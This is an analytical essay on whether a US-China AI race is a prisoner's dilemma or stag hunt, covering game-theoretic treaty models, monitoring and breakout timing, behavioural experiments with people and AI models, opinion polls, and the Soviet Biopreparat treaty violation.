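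They also claim that a treaty could work with far from perfect verification, because a mutual race is so much worse than mutual restraint. But how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back depends instead on two other losses: what it loses by racing when the rival holds back, and what it loses by holding back when the rival races. In the earlier stag hunt, where restraining alone was a catastrophe, those losses were 1 and 12, so the country had to be at least 12/13 confident. It could accept less than even odds only if it lost more by racing alone than by being left behind. The prospect of a decisive advantage makes the race frightening, but it also makes being left behind worse, so a treaty is harder to trust.

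In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that proponents of racing assume, in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and restraining alone 0. They lower the payoff of a mutual race to 1 because haste raises several largely independent risks, among them misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to machines, and solving the alignment problem would remove only some of them. Next they lower the payoff of racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Finally, they raise the payoff of mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war, which turns the game into a stag hunt.

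Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to look only at the order of these numbers. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma when they add the risks of a mutual race. When they doubt the decisive advantage, racing alone ties with mutual restraint. Only the assumed benefits of cooperation break the tie, so that step matters most, and Dodge and Hochberg deny those benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have made their case stronger at the first step, because many of the dangers they list would also threaten a country that raced alone, yet they don't lower its payoff to reflect this.

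### Whether a lead would be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. Very advanced AI might defeat a country that had only today's models but give no decisive advantage over a rival one step behind. If AI improves in many small steps, the leader may need to be fifteen steps ahead for such an advantage, and each new step may be harder to take than to copy. They also share Bauschard's doubt that better software can supply the weapons needed for a war, since robotics has lagged behind.

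If China falls behind, it could also steal the leader's model weights or sabotage its data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that people generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security against theft, where level five would stop the best-resourced state attackers. Some strategists would build a policy on such threats, with each government ready to disable any project that comes too close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure about this policy because missiles might be the only remaining threat to a project hardened against hackers.

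The best answer to these doubts is that AI may soon do most AI research. A small lead could then grow quickly, before a rival could copy or sabotage the leader's work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, and that no government would hold the advantage if control were lost. That risk lowers the value of winning, but it does not show that the winner would always lose control. Their doubts about speed are also less convincing now than in July 2025, given the acceleration Amodei has reported.

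Doubts about whether an AI lead would give a decisive advantage weaken the case for racing, but they also weaken part of the case against it. If a lead of some months is not decisive, China has less reason to start a war over it. If such a lead is decisive, as some hawks believe, winning the race would be enormously valuable, but the rival would have strong reason to attack before either side won. Someone can consistently doubt the decisive advantage and still argue that racing risks war only because a false belief in that advantage could start a war as easily as a true one.

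### Which disagreements are about logic

Some claims in this debate are mistaken whatever payoffs one assumes. Even if losing the race would be terrible, a country does not necessarily gain by breaking a pause its rival is keeping. The danger of a mutual race also does not show that restraint is stable, because the danger is just as real in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side has an incentive to race whatever the other does. Finally, a model that assumes the leader keeps its advantage under a deal does not refute the objection that a deal would end that advantage.

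The hawk's remaining answers are good ones, and concern the size of the risk and the value of winning. Leaders may think the risk is low. With the forum post's payoffs, a president who sees a 1 per cent chance of disaster expects 0.9 from building alone and 0 from a mutual pause. The post cites higher estimates from company heads, including 10 per cent or more from Amodei and Musk, but they would not be the ones deciding whether to agree to a pause. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* added that an ageing leader might see superintelligence as a way to avoid death and live almost for ever, and would then place a very high value on winning.

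The two governments may also disagree about the risks and rewards. Abraham and colleagues assume that they agree, but admit that different perceptions could change each country's choice. Under Conitzer's payoffs, if damage is not additive and America puts *r* at 3/2 while China puts it at 3/4, China will start whatever America does. America would have kept a mutual pause, but it does better to start if China does, and both end up racing because China is less worried.

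No formula can determine whose estimate of *r* is right. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to begin recursive self-improvement. The proposals ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to ensuring that the AI would not send out probes to take over most of the universe. Conitzer thought they differed so much because the participants were imagining different futures. If specialists who all worry about AI cannot agree on what the danger is, officials in Washington and Beijing are unlikely to arrive separately at the same estimate. Yet a deal needs both governments' estimates to be high enough, and none of these models includes a measurement of China's.

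## A model of cheating, detection and response

A hawk who thinks America and China are in a prisoner's dilemma can agree that racing is dangerous for both and still expect China to cheat. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts from that position in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). He gives both governments the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and lets either advance in secret during a pause. He then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating, and whether both governments would pay for it.

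### How long a halted leader stays ahead

If China cheats while America keeps the pause, America has until China catches up to detect the cheating and restart. Catching up takes longer than the lead itself, because a follower has less and less to copy as it nears a leader that has stopped.

In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research closes the gap at a steady rate of *a* a month, and diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G* when the leader halts, it initially shrinks by *a* + *δG* a month, then more slowly as diffusion contributes less. If *u* = *δG*/*a* is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment of the halt, the follower catches up after *T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months.

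Suppose *u* is 3.9 and *δ* is about 13 per cent. At first the follower closes about 17 per cent of the original gap each month, some 13 points by copying and the rest by its own research. Copying contributes less than 7 points a month by the time half the gap is left, and almost nothing near the end. The first half of the gap takes just under four months to close and the second half just over eight, so a lead that the follower would close in six months at its initial speed lasts twelve.

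Gan took the twelve-month figure from *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind Plan A. The group judged that America leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if America halted, since much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Gan worked backwards from these estimates to the share of China's progress that must come from such diffusion, which is 94 per cent with a four-month lead, 80 per cent with six months and 58 per cent with eight. In his full simulation, where better AI speeds up research, the share is 81 per cent, though nobody has measured it directly.

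### What it takes to deter a breakout

In the game, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the world that advanced AI creates is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one races alone and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. Racing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

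| Outcome | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Racing alone | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Mutual restraint | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Mutual race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Restraining alone | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, both countries race. Under an agreement, they first pay for a level of monitoring, which Gan measures by how many findings per month it would produce against a cheating country. Each country then secretly chooses whether to comply. If one cheats and a finding arrives within the response window, the injured country restarts and both get 1.0, as in a mutual race. Otherwise, the cheating country gets 3.2.

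A cheat therefore gains 0.7 if it escapes detection and loses 1.5 if it is caught. Cheating has no expected gain once the chance of detection reaches 32 per cent. Reaching that chance within twelve months requires about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

The second condition is that both governments want to sign. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 points more than a mutual race, and Gan assumes that monitoring subtracts 27 points for each finding per month. Neither government would therefore accept monitoring that produces more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. Deterrence needs less than that, so the agreement can hold at the start.

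This is a useful reply to people who demand near-certain detection, because a much lower chance of being caught can deter a cheat that would lose more from failure than it would gain from success. But if China did attempt a breakout, it would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even with all the monitoring both governments were willing to pay for, it would succeed about half the time. Cutting the success rate to 10 per cent would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what they would pay for. America's safety would thus depend heavily on Chinese leaders weighing the payoffs as Gan assumes. If they valued racing alone at 4 instead of 3.2, with the other payoffs unchanged, deterrence would need 0.058 findings a month and no agreement could start.

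Signing an agreement does not guarantee restraint either. Even with enough monitoring, a mutual race remains an equilibrium, because a government that expects its rival to cheat does better to cheat too. At the minimum level of monitoring, compliance and cheating are equally good for a government that is certain its rival will comply, so the slightest doubt makes racing the better choice. Raising monitoring to 0.04 findings a month turns the game into a stag hunt, in which each government must be about 64 per cent confident that the other will comply before complying is the better choice. With the extra monitoring, mutual restraint is worth 1.42, which is still more than racing.

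### Whether the injured country would respond

Detection deters cheating only if the cheat expects a response. Iklé (1960) made this point for RAND in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, and Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, called what follows detection the fundamental question of compliance. In Gan's example, the injured country responds because restarting is worth 1.0 and continuing to wait is worth 0.6.

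Restarting only restores the race that would have happened without an agreement. Iklé also considered harsher measures, which would work with less reliable monitoring. If a detected cheat got 0 instead of 1.0, a 22 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating. Plan A includes a very harsh penalty of this kind. America would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the AI research organisation Forethought, doubts that either government would carry out the threat. The injured country would expect to lose its own data centres in return, and the cheat might already have copied its improved models elsewhere.

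Even the milder threat to restart can lose credibility if a race is dangerous enough. The catastrophe risks in the game are lower than those in Gan's own simulation, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time and a completed 36-month mutual pause reduces that to 2.3 per cent. When he puts the simulation's figures into the game, America would rather stay paused after catching China cheating than join the race. China knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk of racing has fallen enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4.

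If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk rather than 75 per cent, the threat is credible from the first day. But avoiding a race is then worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. Greater fear of AI makes a deal more valuable, but it can also make a country unwilling to enforce the deal when the other cheats.

### Why time runs out

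The pause in Gan's model stops both countries from improving their AI systems, but not from adding chips. He assumes that compute doubles every six months and that doubling the speed of research takes four times as much compute. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause therefore begins with twice the research speed of one that starts on the first day, and it takes less time to close the same gap.

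| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings a month needed | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 18.9, the response window has shrunk to 6.9 months, and the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs as much as either country gains from the deal. At month 24, governments could still buy enough monitoring, but their payoff would be 0.70, compared with 1.0 from racing. An inspectorate that takes ten months to find a secret programme would be fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later.

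This quantifies the fear, raised by Alexander's reader, that China might build chip factories throughout a pause. An American official who compared only the two countries' best models would see an unchanged lead.

Forethought reached a harsher version of the same conclusion four months earlier. Under Plan A, compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the plan, that ten times as much compute makes AI's self-improvement about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosive improvement in AI that once would have taken a year would take about two weeks. In 2040 it would take about a day. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the danger of idle compute, which it calls "dry tinder", and has proposed destroying data centres to deal with it.

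The more direct remedy is to limit chips. Forethought suggests banning new compute and chip factories while letting software advance slowly, which would remove the growth that drives Gan's clock. The drawback is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Forethought also thinks that larger models with readable reasoning are probably safer than smaller, more efficient ones without it. In *Plan A*'s suggestions for further work, one author sketches a version that would rely mainly on limiting compute, and expects it to be easier to enforce.

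A forum post, *AI breakout time* (2026), proposes keeping the response window at a fixed length instead. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. The post recommends holding AI two to three years from dangerous capabilities, partly because progress in AI is harder to predict than uranium enrichment. If that time shrank, the authorities would lower the permitted level of AI or the number of chips anyone could hold. In September 2026, its writer thought this might mean destroying some of the best existing models. Such a treaty could outlast Gan's, but companies and their customers would have to give up products they already use.

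### What moves the date

A date as exact as month 18.9 is misleading unless one sees how far it moves. These are the results when Gan changes one feature of the example at a time:

| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
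| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Copying supplies 61% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81% | 8.0 |
| Copying supplies 41% | 2.5 |
| The follower has the leader's compute but is still six months behind | Never |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race instead of 50% | 10.8 |

The game ends at month 31.8, because a breakout begun later could not succeed before the 36-month pause expires. Halving the assumed price of monitoring adds more time than any other change in the table, though whether engineers can achieve this is a separate question.

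Matched safety research works by making restraint more attractive. In the simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. Applying that reduction to the game lowers the risk under mutual restraint from 10 per cent to 6.8 per cent and raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting, and each government will pay for more monitoring.

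The rows on copying are the most useful to a hawk. A follower that relies on its own research does not slow down much as it approaches the leader, and it gains more from growing compute than one that copies. In the main example, China's own research runs at 13 per cent of the American pace, as it would with 1.7 per cent of America's compute used equally well. But according to Forethought, Plan A puts American compute before the deal at about ten times China's. If China used its compute as well as America does, its own research would run at about 32 per cent of the American pace, and Gan's table would put the last date somewhere between month 2.5 and month 8.

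The deal itself could make this worse. Under Plan A, by Forethought's figures, China's compute would rise to more than half of America's by 2040, and both countries would publish their algorithms. Both changes would shorten the response window. A supporter of restraint who accepts Gan's analysis should therefore want a cap that preserves the compute gap, or much cheaper monitoring. If monitoring cost half the baseline, an agreement could at least start with a rival that had equal compute and was six months behind.

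If the countries are also equally capable, a breakout immediately puts the cheating country ahead. An agreement can then start only if that country needs a lead of more than 6.9 months to do anything decisive.

America's expected advantage in a race also makes China more tempted to cheat. If America would win 55 per cent of control, China gains less from avoiding the race. Like the models of Roussel and colleagues and of Abraham and colleagues, Gan's game cannot test the objection that a deal would itself erode America's advantage, because Gan gives each country the same share of control under a mutual pause as in a mutual race.

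### What a successful breakout would win

The time China needs to overtake a paused America matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In one of Gan's simulations, China cheats from the first day and America waits for the full three years. China passes the frozen American models, but then has nobody left to copy and progresses slowly through its own research. America restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. If all that matters is who builds such AI first, China gains little by cheating, even when nobody notices. A breakout is dangerous if China can use its temporary lead before America restarts, for instance to launch a cyberattack whose damage America cannot repair. Critics who want to use Gan's dates need to show that such a lead would be useful, which is easier the more China can do with its own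 research.

Gan's payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative, and he says no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The game also covers only one round of decisions at a time. Governments that expected to renew an agreement repeatedly might cheat less, but false alarms could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, and says he checked the output himself.

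The simulation's results also depend on what happens after one country finishes. If that ends the danger everywhere, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. A one-year mutual pause with safety research cuts this to 27 per cent, but America could cut it to 29 per cent by pausing alone for the same year. China's participation allows a longer pause, because America cannot pause alone for more than twelve months without falling behind. A two-year mutual pause cuts the risk to 7 per cent.

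One-sided rules can also backfire. The AI Futures Project's preferred domestic rule caps the risk each company may run in a month. In Gan's simulation, the cap lowers the risk from American AI considered by itself but raises the risk to the world from 80 to 97 per cent. It slows America most when AI is nearly at its most capable, which gives an unrestrained Chinese programme time to catch up.

If China's programme instead continues to completion after America finishes, a race ends in catastrophe 99 per cent of the time, and a two-year mutual pause only lowers that to 79 per cent. China's safety research is half as productive as America's in this scenario, so its AI remains dangerous after American AI has become fairly safe. The risk falls from 79 per cent to 7 only if the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's programme. Gan suggests it might do this through a "defensive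 intervention", but a government that feared its rival's superintelligence would hardly see that as defensive, and the model's pause agreement has no terms for it.

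## Experiments in which people and AI models play a race

Gan's agreement deters a breakout only if leaders weigh the payoffs as he assumes. Experiments with paid volunteers can at least test whether ordinary people in a race weigh them that way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online to play rival companies developing a technology. They analysed the choices of 338 of the 471 people they recruited, after dropping those who failed a comprehension test, ran out of time or lost their partner. The players' average age was 28, and 44 per cent were South African.

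In each round, both players simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each then saw what the other had chosen. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending, so neither player knew which round would be the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

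Unsafe moves also carried a delayed risk. At the end, the winner, or each player in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. A loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. For example, a winner in the 60 per cent group who had chosen it in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

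### What the payoffs reward

In a single round, two safe players earn 1 unit each and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If only one plays unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. A round on its own is therefore a deadlock, since both players earn more when both play unsafe than when both play safe.

The setback changes this over a whole race, which lasts nine rounds on average. Two players who always play safe will tie, so each earns half the prize plus nine units, or 59. Two players who always play unsafe earn 50 plus 18, but keep it only if they avoid a setback, so each expects 68 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the maximum risk. Mutual safety pays more once *p* exceeds 9/68, or about 13 per cent. Applying Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas to players who choose one course and stick to it gives these expected earnings:

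| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe | Safe alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% (no such group) | 59 | 85.1 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is between about 13 and 51 per cent, but the experiment has no group in that range. The two higher-risk groups, at 60 and 90 per cent, both play a stag hunt. At 60 per cent risk, a player choosing once and for all should play safe only if the rival is at least 68 per cent likely to do the same, whereas at 90 per cent risk a likelihood of 3 per cent is enough.

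Real players could change course during the race, which makes playing unsafe once tempting even at the highest risk level, 90 per cent. In a nine-round race at that level, one unsafe move against a rival who always plays safe wins by half a step and carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. It is worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe. Always playing safe is therefore never stable in this game. At 90 per cent, the stable strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move.

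### How people played

From the second round on, people played unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found almost no difference, about 0.03 of a standard deviation. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among gambles, did not predict how they raced either.

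The 10 per cent group played unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. But Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk.

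These results should worry anyone who expects governments to hold back once they learn how dangerous a race is. The increase from 60 to 90 per cent made safe play a much better choice, but people took risks just as often.

Players responded more to each other. A player's odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent. Being a full step behind, meaning that the rival had made two more unsafe moves, would raise the same 50 per cent chance to about 57 per cent. The evidence for this second effect is thin. Its *p*-value is 0.048, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05, and rises to 0.113 if the regression leaves out each player's first move. Fernández Domingos and Han chose the analyses behind both findings after seeing that their registered predictions had failed. In the regression they had planned, which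 gives each pair its own baseline, both effects narrowly miss significance.

The title of their paper also claims more than the regressions support. The estimated effect of falling behind applies after a round in which both players were safe. After a round in which both were unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and the player in front is slightly more likely to play unsafe again. This may be partly because unsafe moves put players in front, so the leaders include many people who would have played unsafe anyway. Such data could hide a real fear of falling behind, but to measure it properly, the experiment would need to assign players' positions at random.

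Because players responded to a rival's last move, a breach of an agreement would probably provoke another breach, but restraint would also encourage restraint. Players could see every unsafe move one round later but still played unsafe more than half the time. However, they could not talk, make promises or punish a rival except by speeding up themselves, so the experiment tests a race without a treaty. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding commitments, monitoring or a coordinated slowdown to later versions.

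### A risk that falls only on the winner

Because the loser never suffers a setback, a player who expects to lose can speed up without danger. When the winner has a 90 per cent risk of a setback, losing can even yield more than winning. Suppose one player is always unsafe, while the other starts safe and then copies the first. The copier finishes half a step behind and earns 16.6 units on average. The winner averages only 11.8, because a setback takes everything.

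The game's rules fit an accident that mainly harms the country whose AI caused it, which is also the case in which realists have most reason to refuse a deal. An AI catastrophe that hit both countries would ruin the follower too. Some of the extra risk-taking by players who were behind may therefore reflect the game's rules, and a government that feared losing control of its AI would have less reason to take such risks. But a shared risk would also make caution less attractive in one respect, because a careful player could not escape a disaster that its rival caused. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

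### AI models in the same race

Analysts might use AI models to try out many treaty designs, since simulations cost less than experiments with people. The evidence so far suggests that the results would depend heavily on which model they picked. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven models each play the two-player game against copies of itself. They compared 60 sequences of play from each model with those of 340 people.

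Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 per cent for three of Google's Gemini models. Only GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, came close to the human average.

Even that match was superficial. Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the sequences into eleven common patterns. People's play included all eleven, but 52 per cent of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of them. All of Claude Opus 5's sequences fell into two patterns, both beginning with a round of mutual safety. Individual models' play thus varied much less than people's, so simulating a race by running one model many times would make the outcome look more predictable than it is.

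Some AI models responded to risk more as theory predicts than people did. In Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, where successful strategies spread by imitation, unsafe play falls from 98 per cent at 60 per cent risk to 2 per cent at 90 per cent risk. Claude Opus 5 similarly played unsafe in nearly every low-risk decision and almost never at high risk. To match what people did, Fernández Domingos and Han had to add a great deal of random behaviour to their model. If governments behave more like these volunteers than like Opus, predictions based on carefully calculated payoffs will be too confident.

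Pham and colleagues also told some models that the executive running their company was cautious or risk-seeking. Depending on the model, unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points more common under the least cautious description than under the most cautious one. If an analyst asked a model to play a cautious or a reckless Chinese leader, its choices would therefore mostly reflect the prompt's description of that leader.

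Falling behind had no consistent effect either. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it led. With a description that favoured risk, it played unsafe less often when it was last (50 per cent) than when it led (63 per cent). GPT-5.4-nano's rate hardly varied with its position.

It is also uncertain how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent. The test did not include the seven models they compared with people, which may have done better.

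### From volunteers to governments

If positions are assigned at random, an experiment like Fernández Domingos and Han's can show how falling behind changes the risks people take when everything else stays the same, but not how the US or Chinese government would act. The players had a few pounds at stake and two minutes for each decision, whereas a government can consult experts, spy on its rival, bargain over chips and delay a decision for months. A government also has factions that want different things.

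Players in simulation games can negotiate and break their word. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues used such games to study AI races in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025). But people playing a simulation game know that no country will suffer for their mistakes, so these games are better for finding moves that planners had overlooked than for estimating how likely a government is to cheat.

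### Surveys on slowing alone and slowing together

Voters' opinions affect which treaties a president can defend. Many polls ask Americans to choose between safety and speed without saying whether China would slow down too. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters in which 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach to AI and 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Only 9 per cent preferred speed, and 11 per cent were unsure.

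Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 poll with blunter wording about the downside. Most voters wanted stricter rules even at the risk of losing America's lead. Of these poll questions, this one is the closest to unilateral restraint, though "stricter rules" could mean much less than a slowdown.

Americans also value leading in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 72 per cent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of the United States leading the world in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Someone can want to be ahead and still care more about safety. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, after Trump had rejected a slowdown. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026)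 reports that about 8 in 10 of them said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China, and 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast.

Some survey questions are about limits that would bind other countries. In a survey of 1,202 American adults in July and August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found that majorities in both parties supported an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which would limit one use of AI but not its development.

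Support for the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in March 2023 is a closer test of attitudes to mutual restraint. Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* reports that about 35 per cent of the students surveyed supported pausing large-scale AI development "for at least six months worldwide", while 43 per cent disagreed. In a YouGov poll, about 60 per cent of Americans favoured a pause. Students at leading universities may not share the views of China's leaders, and some may have objected because a pause would freeze China in second place, not because they thought AI was safe. Still, the results don't support the idea that educated Chinese people favour a pause more than Americans do.

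Americans who like the idea of a joint limit may also doubt that China would keep to it. A poll by America's New Majority Project, from 2024 or earlier, found that 74 per cent of respondents, and 66 per cent of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements limiting AI.

These polls differ too much in date, sample and wording to show how much support a Chinese commitment would add. Researchers could measure this by asking a random half of a survey's respondents about an American slowdown and the other half about a verified slowdown by both countries. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report, used this kind of split, with some Americans rating their own country's AI research and others rating China's.

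Experts' views matter more for the details of a treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking AI experts in both countries which risks they see and which methods of dealing with those risks look most promising. The answers could help negotiators decide when to end a pause, but the paper predicts that many would contradict each other, with no clear majority.

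## Biopreparat and cheating on a treaty without inspections

Members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union broke that promise for years while the United States kept it. Experiments and polls cannot show whether a government would do this. Russia still keeps the military archives closed, so historians rely on defectors, interviews with former weapons scientists, some Communist Party papers and declassified Western documents. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas used such sources for their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, and each has since published a shorter account.

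### How the programme grew behind the ban

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, when it could produce 650 tons of agent a month, according to Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*. No treaty required this. Moscow opposed Britain's proposed treaty on biological weapons until 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that American and Soviet negotiators then cut on-site inspections and a ban on research from the British draft. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

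By then the Soviet leadership had already decided to break it. Leitenberg dates the approval of a massive expansion to the end of 1971, while Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places it between 1969 and 1971. Zilinskas attributes much of the decision to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who wanted money for modern genetics and saw that generals would pay for it as weapons work, though nobody would fund it for medicines. He also quotes Leonid Brezhnev as telling the Politburo in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" to get their credit and technology. If the quotation is accurate, Brezhnev was using détente much as hawks fear China would use AI talks.

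The Soviet government set up the nominally civilian organisation Biopreparat in 1973 or 1974. Its institutes made vaccines, drugs and veterinary products, but Davis estimates that this work was not much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any site. The secrecy extended to the staff. Scientists at one level of clearance were told that they were defending the country against American germ weapons, and they learned that their own work was offensive only when they reached the next level.

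Sources disagree about the programme's size. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, counts about 65,000 people across 40 to 50 facilities in the whole programme, with roughly 30,000 in Biopreparat. Davis gives Biopreparat at least 50,000 people at 52 sites, and the Defence Ministry another 15,000. Part of the gap may come from what they counted, since Smithson's Biopreparat figure covers only weapons work and Davis's sites include garages and workshops.

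Leitenberg writes that by 1990 the Soviets had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them. Seven or eight standby plants could together have begun producing thousands of tons within a year of an order. Smithson reports that one of these, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months. Some of the highest production figures come from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, and American intelligence concluded that he had exaggerated them.

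### Sverdlovsk, the defectors and Yeltsin

In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a Defence Ministry plant in Sverdlovsk after workers failed to replace a ventilation filter. Dozens of people downwind died. Ten days after the accident, an official told hospital doctors that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, and Soviet diplomats repeated this story for years.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, was the first senior insider to reach the West. He defected to Britain in October 1989 by most accounts, though Zilinskas gives March. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Gorbachev denied it existed, but Politburo papers show he knew about it.

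Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in January 1992 and ordered an end to the work that April. CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention* lists a headline from the newspaper Izvestiya, "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived". Alibek defected in the autumn and described the programme in far more detail. Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the officers who had run it, but he never did. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let British and American experts into its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. The three main laboratories stayed closed, and under Vladimir Putin Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission.

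### Who applies the case to AI

Biopreparat is a better precedent for the hawks than Versailles, where the other powers knew that Germany was cheating. The Soviet Union spent 17 years expanding a programme banned by a treaty it had signed, inside institutes that also made medicines, while the United States had stopped its own. The Soviet case also fits Dodge and Hochberg's claim that domestic law holds only one side to a treaty, because Soviet scientists who objected to the work had no free press or independent legislature to turn to.

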